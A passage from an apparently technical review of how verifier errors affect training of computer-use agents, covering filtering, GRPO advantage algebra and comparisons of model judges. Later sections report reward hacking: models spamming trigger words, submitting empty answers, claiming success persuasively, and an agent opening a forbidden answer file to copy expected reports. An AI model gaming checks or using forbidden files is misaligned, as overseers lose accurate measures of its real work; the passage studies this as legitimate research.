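ProRe cost about 6.3 cents per verdict, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 cents for the judges that only read trajectories. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA took 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens per attempt, and the generated checker took 60 seconds and 16,000 tokens. The 51,200 verdicts of the modest training run in *OSReward* would occupy virtual machines for almost 1,400 hours if each took 97 seconds. Many machines can share that work, but each must stay available until the verifier finishes with it.

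Better questions from the verifier can save much of this time. In an example from Zhizhou Wang and colleagues, every slide of a presentation needs speaker notes. GPT-5.4's question required comparing all the slides, and the probing model kept scrolling without reaching a verdict. Their trained verifier looked for a single slide without notes, found one and stopped.

Training rewarded a correct verdict with 1.0 if the verifier hadn't probed the environment and 0.7 if it had. A wrong verdict received −0.7 without probing and −0.3 with it. If probing made the verdict 90% reliable, the expected reward with probing would be 0.60. The verifier would then earn more by not probing only if it had more than about a 76% chance of being right from the screenshots alone.

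On OSWorld, the trained four-billion-parameter verifier agreed with the official checker on 82.0% of attempts, while GPT-5.4 agreed on 81.9% in the same role. The trained verifier used less than half as many tokens as GPT-5.4 to probe the environment. When it couldn't probe, its agreement fell to 74.1%.

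## How verifier errors change what an agent learns

The simplest way to train on verdicts is filtering, where the agent learns to imitate only the attempts that passed. *ANCHOR* (2026), for instance, uses a model verifier to filter synthetic trajectories for computer-use agents. Annotators who judged 100 of the trajectories without seeing the verdicts agreed with the verifier on 87. Reinforcement learning also uses the attempts that failed, so it does more damage when the verifier fails a correct attempt, and the agent can learn to produce incorrect attempts that the verifier passes.

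### Keeping only the attempts that passed

Suppose 200 of an agent's 1,000 attempts succeed. The last-screenshot judge that Sun and colleagues ran on OSWorld and the Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues would keep very different training sets, if both had the error rates measured in their own studies:

| | Last-screenshot judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| FPR | 0.279 | 0.01 |
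| Successes kept | 150 | 136 |
| Failures kept | 223 | 8 |
| Share of kept attempts that succeeded | 40% | 94% |

The Universal Verifier loses 14 more successes but keeps out 215 more failures. Rewriting the precision formula as a ratio shows why the FPR matters so much:

successes kept ÷ failures kept = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [TPR ÷ FPR]

The ratio of the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) to its false positive rate (FPR) would increase by about half if the TPR rose from 0.68 to 1, but 28-fold if the FPR fell from 0.279 to 0.01.

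The 94% could easily change for the same reason. If the Universal Verifier made errors at the rates measured on its other test set, only 68% of the attempts it kept would be successful. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the shares for the two verifiers in the table would be 12% and 78%.

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured what such failures cost, using programming problems with hidden tests that supply the true label. They trained a small language model on 1,300 of its own solutions and varied only the share that was correct:

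| Correct share of the training solutions | Gain in accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 87.5% | 6.3 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points |

The gain from training is almost exactly proportional to the share of training examples that are correct. If that held for computer use, a training set with 40% correct examples would give 40% of the gain from a fully correct set of the same size. Nobody has shown that it does, and it might not, because a failed desktop attempt may contain many useful steps before the mistake.

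Missed successes barely affected accuracy in these experiments. When Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem and filled the training set from the rest, accuracy changed by only 0.03 points. Letting in a quarter of false positives lowered it by 1.6 points. A strict filter needs more attempts to fill a training set of a given size, and computer-use attempts are slow. But in the example above, the stricter Universal Verifier needs only slightly more attempts to collect each real success than the last-screenshot judge (7.4 versus 6.7).

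This result depends on which successes the filter misses. Zhou and colleagues kept some correct solutions for every problem, but if a filter rejects every solution to certain tasks, the training set will contain no examples of those tasks, even after more sampling.

A second experiment used a weak check that developers might really choose. A model wrote video games, and a lenient filter tested only whether the game engine could open each project. The filter accepted 887 of 888 projects, but only 73 launched without errors. Before the model trained on filtered projects, 8.8% of its games for new tasks launched without errors. After one round of training on projects that the lenient filter had accepted, 8.6% did. After a round on the same number of projects that had launched without errors, 13.6% did.

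### What GRPO does with a wrong verdict

When the verifier rejects a real success, a filter only leaves that attempt out of training, but GRPO trains the agent away from it. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two successes, each success got an advantage of +1.73. If the verifier wrongly fails one of them, the other gets +2.65 and the rejected success gets −0.38, the same as the six real failures. If the verifier passes both successes and one failure, all three get +1.29, so training reinforces the failure as strongly as the successes.

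Over many attempts, some of this damage averages out. Suppose for now that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the attempt truly succeeded. A success then earns a reward of TPR on average, and a failure earns FPR. With a true reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and J = TPR − FPR, one formula covers both:

expected reward = FPR + J × true reward

If a share s of the attempts succeed, the group's mean reward is FPR + J × s on average. GRPO subtracts this mean from each reward:

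expected reward − group mean = J × (true reward − s)

The FPR cancels out because every attempt receives it, whether it succeeded or not. This leaves the signal a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by J. With a 20% success rate, a perfect verifier gives successes +0.80 and failures −0.20. The two judges still give successes a higher signal than failures, but the gap is smaller. The last-screenshot judge (J = 0.47) gives +0.38 and −0.09, and the Universal Verifier (J = 0.67) gives +0.54 and −0.13.

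Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards (σ), so the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by about J ÷ σ. The verifier's errors also affect σ, so two verifiers with the same J can train an agent differently.

### Learning, drifting and unlearning

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) turn this difference into an equation for how the share of wrong answers, w, changes during training. In its simplest form, with η as the learning rate:

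rate of change of w = −η × (J ÷ σ) × [w × (1 − w)]²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the model only drifts. If J is negative, the verifier is more likely to pass a failure than a success, and training makes the model worse.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final result. At a J of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as long. This conclusion assumes that the verifier's errors are random given whether an attempt succeeded, that updates are small, that each update uses fresh attempts, and that the model sometimes succeeds at the start. It also assumes no KL penalty, which is commonly added to penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a KL penalty, accuracy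 settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training doesn't fully compensate for a noisy verifier.

They tested the theory by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipping correct verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training:

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
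| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. But the runs ended after 1,410 updates, so they don't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training.

At a J of 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues connect this to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training, but their theory predicts faster late progress when there are no false negatives, the opposite of what they observed. The factor J ÷ σ explains the result better. At a success rate of 12.8%, a verifier that makes only false negatives passes few attempts, so σ is small (0.19) and J ÷ σ is 1.56. A verifier that makes only false positives passes about three quarters of attempts, so σ is 0.44 and J ÷ σ is 0.68. In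 groups of eight, as in the experiment, much of this difference disappears, because about 73% of the groups judged by the first verifier would contain no PASS. Above a 50% success rate, J ÷ σ is higher for the verifier with false positives. False positives may therefore do more harm mainly when agents still fail most of the time.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared verifiers with equal J under GRPO. The verifier with false negatives produced larger updates, but part of the increase pushed the model away from correct solutions. A strict verifier therefore does more harm in reinforcement learning than in filtering, where it does very little.

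*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares two model judges as sources of reward for programming tasks. The smaller judge had slightly higher recall than the larger one but lower precision, and training with it gave worse results. Each judge was used in only one training run, and its precision was measured on the model trained with it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false positives.

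### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, simple algebra can recover the true reward on average. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) solve the expected-reward formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) ÷ J

For the last-screenshot judge, a PASS becomes a reward of +1.53 and a FAIL becomes −0.59. The judge passes 75% of successful runs, so their average reward is 1, while the average for failed runs is 0.

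Standard GRPO cancels this correction. Subtracting FPR shifts all the rewards equally and dividing by J scales them all by the same factor, so both changes disappear when GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

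The correction needs both error rates and a J above zero. For mathematics, El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates from about 1,500 labelled answers, a fifth of their training set, after deliberately corrupting half of them. One small model's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2% with the correction. For code, two models gained 0.1 and 1.5 points.

These gains call for caution. In one standard GRPO comparison, applying only the part of the correction that cancels out lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%. By El Mansouri and colleagues' own argument, that change should have had no effect, so the drop may be chance. Most of their gains with real reward models are smaller than this drop. When Dr. GRPO uses the same two rates for every task, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1 ÷ J, which makes the training steps larger but doesn't identify which passes are wrong.

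To obtain the rates for computer use, someone has to label real attempts, and the rates can change as the agent improves. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) acknowledge both problems in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, which applies the same formula to computer-use agents with separate rates for macOS, Windows and Linux.

### Random and exploitable errors

These formulas all assume that wrong verdicts are random, so every failed attempt has the same chance of passing, however the agent failed. As long as J is above zero, the agent can then raise its reward only by succeeding more often, not by failing in a particular way. Random errors are therefore milder than errors that depend on how the agent fails.

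Real verifiers often make the same mistake whenever an attempt has a certain property. Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.68 and an average FPR of 0.01, but always passes one unusual kind of failure. That kind of failure gets a reward of 1, while real success gets 0.68 on average. The overall J of 0.67 looks good, but if the agent finds this kind of failure and can repeat it, training will favour it over doing the task.

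In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They take the distinction between random and systematic errors from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), who trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Since the right answers were known, Egashira and colleagues could plant errors in the verifier and track the true accuracy throughout:

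| Planted error | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Rose more slowly, to a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar final level |
| Accepts answers that are only roughly right | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stopped improving too early, at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapsed to 0.6% |

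With a correct verifier, accuracy reached 85.6%. The two trigger words had such different effects because the models learned the behaviour that usually goes with each word. With "Certainly", a model began its answer with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Since every answer passed, training provided little signal for further improvement. With "python", it wrote a program and made up the output because it had no way to run the program.

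An exploitable error can be rare at first. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases, each appearing in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. When a rarer phrase tended to accompany correct answers, it spread along with them until nearly every answer contained it, and learning stalled. Among phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers, the rarer ones mostly died out, while the common ones caused collapse. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds a similar mechanism in a small GRPO simulation. A trait that correlates with reward becomes more common even if the reward doesn't depend on it, but a trait that never appears can't spread.

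The initial FPR is therefore a poor warning sign. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Egashira and colleagues then restricted it to accepting only errors that were too high, or only errors that were too low. This restriction produced fewer wrong passes at the start but a worse final result, apparently because it trained the model to overestimate or underestimate.

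Using a trusted verifier for every tenth update was enough to get learning past most plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second update. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

Egashira and colleagues introduced verifier errors deliberately, but Gupta and Joshi also report cases in which a model learned to exploit a weakness the verifier already had. One judge tended to accept answers that began like a line of reasoning, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

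Not every systematic false positive has this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi study unit tests that accept some incorrect programs. They report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and that wrong passes didn't increase over 800 training steps. The model apparently didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

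Random noise can also harm training. One model in the survey still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after the rewards for 40% of its training questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Another collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although a J of 0.4 predicted only slower learning.

Filtered training data can also predispose a model to exploit its reward later. In one surveyed study, six models first learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The proportional harm that Zhou and colleagues measured may therefore be an underestimate when the few wrong passes all demonstrate the same trick.

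These experiments concern mathematics and code. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi write that no training studies of agentic verification exist yet. Sumyk and Kosovan's experiments with computer-use agents are at least one exception, but such studies are rarer than those on mathematics and code.

### What this implies for computer use

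The consequences for computer-use agents described here are inferences from the formulas and from experiments in other fields. The clearest is that an agent learns nothing from a task whose checker rejects every attempt, even successful ones, because equal rewards give GRPO no signal. The average FNR doesn't reveal this problem. If every checker randomly rejects half of all successes, the average FNR is 50% and every task still provides a weakened signal. If half the checkers work perfectly and the other half reject everything, the average FNR is also 50%, but half the tasks provide no signal.

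The second pattern may be common among generated checkers. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks that involve tool calls, stored data or code, but not graphical interfaces. They ran each checker on hidden solutions labelled valid or invalid. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. In the records they analysed in detail, at least 88% of the wrong rejections came from checkers that had rejected every solution to the task.

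A training pipeline can easily mistake a task whose checker rejects correct solutions for one that is too hard, because the agent scores zero either way. If these checkers cluster in one application, the agent may hardly learn to use it. CUA-Gym requires a reference solution to score 1.0, which excludes checkers that reject everything but not those that accept only the reference method.

GRPO gets no signal from a checker that passes every attempt or one that rejects every attempt. When checkers are used to filter training data, however, a checker that passes everything lets in every failure, while a task whose checker rejects everything contributes no data. A filtered training set will therefore contain too many attempts from tasks with lenient checkers.

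A checker that accepts only one of several valid routes trains the agent to avoid the others. Suppose two of eight attempts change a setting through the menu and pass, two change it correctly from the command line but fail because the checker reads the wrong file, and the other four really fail. The menu attempts each get an advantage of +1.73. The command-line attempts each get −0.58, the same as the real failures. Over many updates, the agent will probably stop using the command line for such tasks. Similarly, one of Egashira and colleagues' models learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected correct English answers.

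Rejecting a valid alternative to a menu does little harm if the menu always works. It does more harm if the rejected route is faster, safer or the only one available in another application. Yin and colleagues describe a checker for a banking task that rejected valid solutions because they looked up the customer's dispute history, a permitted step that changes nothing. A checker that penalised such lookups but otherwise worked could train an agent to act without checking the facts first.

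Rewards for single steps can also mark correct actions as wrong. *GUI-Libra* (2026) points out that several actions may correctly advance a task, but training data usually confirms only the one the demonstrator chose. If the demonstrator clicked Save, a reward based on that example counts pressing Ctrl+S as a mistake.

Wrong verdicts probably do more harm when attempts are long, as they are in computer use. In its basic form, GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. Wrongly passing a 100-step attempt therefore reinforces the mistake along with the sensible actions around it, and wrongly failing one discourages 100 good actions. Random errors average out only over many attempts, each of which occupies a virtual machine. Rad and colleagues' rule implies that an agent needs about twice as much training with a verifier whose J is 0.47 as with a perfect one.

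Many of these errors will also be systematic, because a programmatic checker's mistakes depend on properties of the agent's work, and the strongest model judges tend to misjudge the same attempts. The easier such an error is to trigger, the more likely an agent is to exploit it. For example, CUA-Gym's expense checker would accept invented amounts in a correctly formatted table, so an agent could trigger the error just by misreading the PDF. GRPO would reward the misreading as much as correct work, and the agent might gradually stop reading the PDF carefully.

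Exploits may spread fastest on the hardest tasks. If all eight attempts in a group fail but one passes the verifier through a loophole, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. On an easier task, real successes would also be rewarded, so the exploit's advantage would be smaller. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that models able to tamper with their verifier learn to cheat most readily when they rarely earn reward honestly.

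### Weak checks and cheating agents

Shi and colleagues distinguish between whether an agent could game a check and whether any agent did, two questions that need different evidence. A developer can test whether a check is weak by giving it bad work and seeing whether the work passes. Finding out whether an agent cheated requires examining what the agent did.

One task asked for a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck based on a messy dataset. The check was flawed, even if every agent did the work honestly. Most of the reward came from matching a set of expected files, so an agent could have scored well by reproducing the expected values without cleaning the data. The check also scored the same figures in all three documents, so one copied number could earn points three times.

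In another task, an agent had to write two reports on financial risk. It found the file with the expected answers and copied the text into its reports, which passed. A stricter comparison with the expected answers would not have caught this, because the copied text matched them exactly. The evidence was in the trajectory, where the agent had opened a file it wasn't supposed to use.

The two problems need different fixes. For the dataset task, Shi and colleagues recompute the results from what the agent submitted, merge repeated criteria and use the reference files only as a secondary check. For the copied reports, a developer can move the answers out of the agent's reach and withhold the reward from attempts that opened them. If a developer treats every pass from a weak check as cheating, honest attempts also lose their reward, which adds false negatives.

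Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to cheat a weak check even if the agent never intends to. The agent may get a wrong pass by accident, and GRPO then makes the same actions more likely. A review that finds no cheating at the start of training is therefore only weak evidence that the agent won't cheat later.

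## What happened when agents were trained on different verifiers

Few training experiments compare a model judge with a hand-written checker as the source of reward, partly because many environments have no checker. *OpenWebRL* (2026), for instance, trains a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on live websites. Wan and colleagues note that it compares its judge only with other model judges or the untrained agent. In July 2026, Wan and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment to replace a benchmark's own checkers with a model judge during training and compare the two.

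### A judge against OSWorld's own checkers

Wan and colleagues used GRPO to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on OSWorld tasks, with a separate agent for each of three domains: Chrome, the presentation program Impress, and operating-system tasks. The reward came from OSWorld's checkers, SeekJudge, CUAJudge, or OS-Themis, a judge that divides an attempt into milestones and verifies each one. SeekJudge gave a graded score, while the others gave only pass or fail.

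Training lasted 75 updates. After every 15, the agents attempted separate test tasks three times, and OSWorld's checkers scored the results. The test figures below average all five rounds and all three domains:

| Reward | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, test tasks | Qwen3-VL, training tasks | Qwen3-VL, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checkers | 46.6% | 22.9% | 56.2% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 37.7% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 25.1% |
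| OS-Themis | 17.6% | 22.5% | 42.8% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 38.9% | 28.0% | 48.9% | 31.6% |

Agents trained on SeekJudge beat agents trained on the checkers by an average of 3.3 points on the test tasks. Wan and colleagues estimate a standard error of 1.15 points for this lead from three pairs of repeated runs. Three pairs give only a rough estimate of the noise, and allowing for that widens the 95% interval to about −0.4 to +6.9 points. Most of the lead also comes from UI-TARS, where it is 5.1 points. For Qwen3-VL it is only 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.6.

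The standard error also excludes variation from the choice of tasks. There were only 58 test tasks: 23 for Chrome, 23 for Impress and 12 for the operating system. On Chrome, SeekJudge's lead for UI-TARS was 3.5 points, which is less than one task. On the operating-system tasks, Qwen3-VL scored 2.5 points higher with the checkers than with SeekJudge. In a further experiment, a change to SeekJudge's reward lowered one model's operating-system score by 10.0 points and raised the other's by 10.3, so results for a single domain are weak evidence.

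The checkers also scored the test, which should have favoured the agents trained on them, because an agent can learn a checker's quirks as well as the task. That makes SeekJudge's lead more impressive. But SeekJudge wasn't fully independent of the checkers, because the small statistical model that combines its scores was trained on about 1,000 attempts that the checkers had labelled. When Wan and colleagues replaced that model with a version fitted without any attempts by the agent being trained, UI-TARS still scored 36.5% on Impress, compared with 38.8% using the original model and 30.4% when trained with the checkers.

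The test scores contain the checkers' own errors too, so telling which agents really succeeded more often would require human labels on the test attempts.

### Why a graded reward might generalise better

The agents trained with checkers did best on the training tasks but not on the test tasks, which suggests overfitting. Each update used eight tasks, so an agent practised each of the 23 Chrome training tasks about 26 times and each of the 12 operating-system tasks 50 times. An agent given an exact pass-or-fail reward could improve by memorising what satisfies a few particular checkers.

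SeekJudge's reward also distinguishes between failures:

reward = trajectory score + 2 × average step score

A step that completes a subgoal scores +0.15, and a harmful mistake scores −0.15. If an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, about two thirds of its groups of eight contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups under an exact pass-or-fail reward. A graded reward can still score an attempt that found the right menu higher than one that never left the start screen. Finding menus and avoiding needless steps may also help on other tasks. These gains could outweigh some scoring errors. The errors might even help a little, since repeating a memorised sequence would no longer earn the same reward each time.

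Wan and colleagues tested the effect of grading by training UI-TARS on Impress with simpler versions of the reward:

| Reward | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checkers, pass or fail | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 21.1% | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, graded trajectory score | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, graded score plus step scores | 30.1% | 38.8% |

These results only partly support the explanation. SeekJudge already beat the checkers when it gave only pass or fail, and grading the trajectory lowered the test score. Adding the step scores raised the score by 5.2 points. But if single runs vary by about 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.8, so even that gain could be noise.

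SeekJudge differs from the checkers in its criteria and errors as well as its grading, and the experiment can't separate these effects. A cleaner test would train one agent on checkers that give partial credit and another on checkers with random errors added. If overfitting explains the result, agents trained on the checkers should catch up as the number of training tasks grows. Longer training might also help them catch up, because their test success was still rising steadily over the 75 updates, although SeekJudge's agents led in all five rounds.

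### A reward that rose without success

During training, Wan and colleagues recorded two verdicts for each of Qwen3-VL's attempts, one from the verifier that supplied the reward and one from OSWorld's checkers. Over the 75 updates, the two pass rates changed as follows:

| Reward | Pass rate under the reward | Pass rate under the checkers |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checkers | +16.0 points | +16.0 points |
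| SeekJudge | +13.7 points | +9.5 points |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 points | +5.1 points |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 points | +5.0 points |

With CUAJudge, the reward rose six times as much as measured success. CUAJudge passed 7.4 percentage points fewer attempts than the checkers at the start of training and 17.7 points more at the end. Wrongly failed attempts by the checkers probably can't account for all of that final gap. In the audit by Cui and colleagues, 8% to 21% of the scripts' FAIL verdicts were wrong, depending on the agent. If the checkers failed a little over half of Qwen3-VL's attempts, errors at that rate would explain about 4 to 11 points of the gap. The agent therefore seems to have learned to do something that CUAJudge accepted but that didn't complete the task, though the pass rates don't show what it was.

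Success on the test tasks followed a similar pattern. Averaged over both models and all three domains, the agents trained with CUAJudge finished with a lower score than they had after the first 15 updates. The same was true of agents trained with OS-Themis, even though its pass rate barely exceeded the checkers', so a strict judge can be hard to exploit and still do little to improve an agent.

Results were better with CUAJudge, which *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduced as an extension of WebJudge. CUAJudge compares the environment's initial and final states, and must cite screenshots and actions as evidence for each requirement. It agreed with people on 93% of verdicts. Training with it raised success by 3 to 29 points across six applications, as measured by the benchmarks' own checkers.

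Their training differed in two ways that may have limited exploitation. After each round, a model wrote new tasks that were harder versions of those the agent mostly passed or simpler parts of those it mostly failed. They also used a KL penalty to limit how far the agent drifted. Wan and colleagues used a small fixed set of tasks and no KL penalty, so a trick that worked on one task had many chances to spread. Neither team varied these conditions while keeping the judge the same, so this is only a possible explanation.

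Generating tasks in this way means that the judge's mistakes also affect which tasks the agent trains on. If CUAJudge wrongly passes most attempts at a task, the task generator treats that task as mastered and produces harder ones. The 93% figure may also not hold once training changes the agent's attempts.

### Training favours precise judges

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, tested several versions of a judge for both accuracy and usefulness in training. Their judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, looks at every screenshot but not at the agent's written responses. The judge runs four times on each attempt, and the attempt gets a reward only if all four verdicts are PASS. Yang and colleagues measured precision and recall on hand-labelled attempts, then trained a separate agent with each version on tasks for Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC:

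| Version of the judge | Precision | Recall | Success of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

Agents trained on verifiers with higher precision performed better, even though those verifiers had lower recall. Ranking the verifiers by Youden's J might have given the opposite order. If 20% of the labelled attempts were successful, for example, J would be 0.51, 0.48 and 0.43 from top to bottom. J ÷ σ, the better guide for GRPO, would be 1.08, 1.15 and 1.16, which matches the order of the agents, though the last two values are nearly equal.

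Another possible explanation is exploitation. If a judge believes the agent's responses, the agent can get more reward by claiming success more convincingly. Either way, the differences between the agents are small. On the full OSWorld benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that the same agent's score varied across repeated evaluations with a standard deviation of about one point, and a test on three applications is probably noisier.

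ZeroGUI raised UI-TARS-7B-DPO's success rate on OSWorld from 17.7% to 20.2%. Training on generated tasks raised it only to 18.2%. The rest of the gain came from a second stage, which trained the agent on the benchmark's test tasks with the judge's verdicts as rewards.

The agent improved overall but got worse on OSWorld's 30 infeasible tasks, where it should report failure. Success on the feasible tasks rose from 11.3% to 15.8%, which implies that correct answers on the infeasible ones fell from about 90% to about 70%. Yang and colleagues suspect that false positives made the agent overconfident, or that the judge knew too little about the software to recognise an impossible request. They had already included some infeasible tasks in the training set to reduce the problem. In a smaller test, success on infeasible tasks was 41% when the training set included such tasks and 22% when it did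 not.

In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter judge, the World State Model, on about 860 evaluations that GPT-4o had written for Chrome attempts. When given every screenshot, the World State Model was correct in 73.9% of its PASS verdicts on OSWorld, compared with only 26.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model ten times larger, under the same conditions. The World State Model also labels individual steps, and GRPO rewards the agent for choosing actions similar to those the judge approved.

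On tasks in VS Code, the untrained agent succeeded 13.0% of the time (9 of 69 attempts). After GRPO, it succeeded 34.8% of the time (24 of 69) with the World State Model as the judge, but only 11.6% (8 of 69) with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Training with the weaker judge didn't improve the agent, but one fewer success doesn't clearly show that it made the agent worse. Training the agent to imitate the attempts that each judge approved also worked better with the World State Model (23.2%) than with Qwen2.5-VL-72B (10.1%).

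How training uses the verdicts also matters. DigiRL and WebRL, two methods from 2024, learn from verdicts on whole attempts and train a second model to estimate how promising each situation is. *SEAgent* tested both methods with the World State Model as judge, and each reached 21.8% across five applications. *SEAgent*'s own method, which uses the World State Model's judgements of single steps, reached 32.2%.

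Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, compared judges as rewards on Android. In OS-Themis, one model selects the milestones that the task requires, and another checks each of them using the screenshots before and after the step. A reviewer then searches for missing milestones and overlooked failures, and a final model gives the verdict. The table shows how often three judges agreed with the benchmarks' checkers on mobile attempts, and how the agents trained on their verdicts did on AndroidWorld:

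| Reward | Judge's accuracy on mobile attempts | Qwen3-VL-4B agent | Qwen3-VL-8B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | – | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| ZeroGUI's judge, run on Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.5% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, run on Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.6% | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, run on Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.3% | 51.3% | 54.7% |

Agents did better when trained with OS-Themis on the small model than with ZeroGUI's judge on a model nearly 30 times larger. On mobile attempts, OS-Themis had higher precision (92.8% vs. 79.3%) but lower recall (78.6% vs. 89.8%), which fits the pattern in *ZeroGUI*. Running OS-Themis on the larger model made it much more accurate but improved the agents by only 0.4 and 1.3 points, or about one AndroidWorld task. Once the judge is accurate enough, something else may limit an agent that trains on just 96 tasks. In a run with 1,024 tasks, the smaller agent reached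 55.6%, but Li and colleagues didn't train a comparison agent with another reward at that scale.

OS-Themis was the best reward in its developers' experiments and one of the weakest in Wan and colleagues'. The underlying model may partly explain the difference. Wan and colleagues ran OS-Themis on Qwen3-VL-8B in their accuracy tests, and if they also did so in training, they used its weaker version. The platforms and tasks also differed. Each team found that its own verifier worked best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than any of these results.

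### Rewards for single steps

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* keeps the outcome reward for the whole attempt and adds a judge's score for each step. The judge groups consecutive actions that serve the same subgoal. It scores how well each action worked and how much its group contributed to the task, then multiplies the two. The training algorithm compares the resulting step scores across all attempts in the GRPO group:

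advantage of a step = outcome advantage + 0.5 × step advantage

On OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's average success rate over three runs was 22.6% before training and 30.4% after GRPO with outcome rewards alone. Adding SeekJudge's step scores brought it to 31.4%, and adding the new judge's scores, to 34.5%. The model was apparently trained and tested on the same three sets of tasks, so part of each gain may come from practice on the test tasks.

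The gain is surprising because the new judge is poor at finding mistakes. On CUAStepBench, it found 57.2% of the mistaken steps, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were mistakes. The formula limits the harm from such errors. In the earlier group with two successes out of eight, every action in a successful attempt gets an outcome advantage of +1.73. If the judge wrongly scores one of these actions one standard deviation below average, the action still gets +1.23. In a failed attempt, an action that scores one standard deviation above average gets −0.08 instead of −0.58, so training hardly discourages it.

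Wan and colleagues had less success with step rewards. When they added each step's score to the trajectory reward, UI-TARS's average test success fell by 3.4 points and Qwen3-VL's barely changed. Their step scores and trajectory reward both came from the judge, while the later paper's formula starts from an outcome verdict that doesn't depend on the step judge. That may be why step scores helped more in the later paper, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

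### Filters for correctness, speed and asking first

Training an agent to imitate unchecked attempts can make it worse. Li and colleagues collected 15,110 attempts on Android and trained two agents to imitate them. Training on only the attempts that OS-Themis had passed raised the agents' success rates on AndroidWorld by 6.9 and 5.0 points, while training on all the attempts lowered both agents' success rates. In programming, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that even a training set in which only 25% of the solutions were correct helped a little.

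A filter can also select for qualities other than success. For Fara-1.5, a family of web agents that Microsoft released in 2026, Awadallah and colleagues kept an attempt only if it passed three separate verifiers:

| What the verifier checks | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Correctness, on live websites | Process score of at least 0.8 from the Universal Verifier |
| Efficiency | Rating of at least 4 out of 5 from a model that looks for loops and unnecessary actions |
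| Asking the user | The agent asked for missing details and for permission whenever it needed them |

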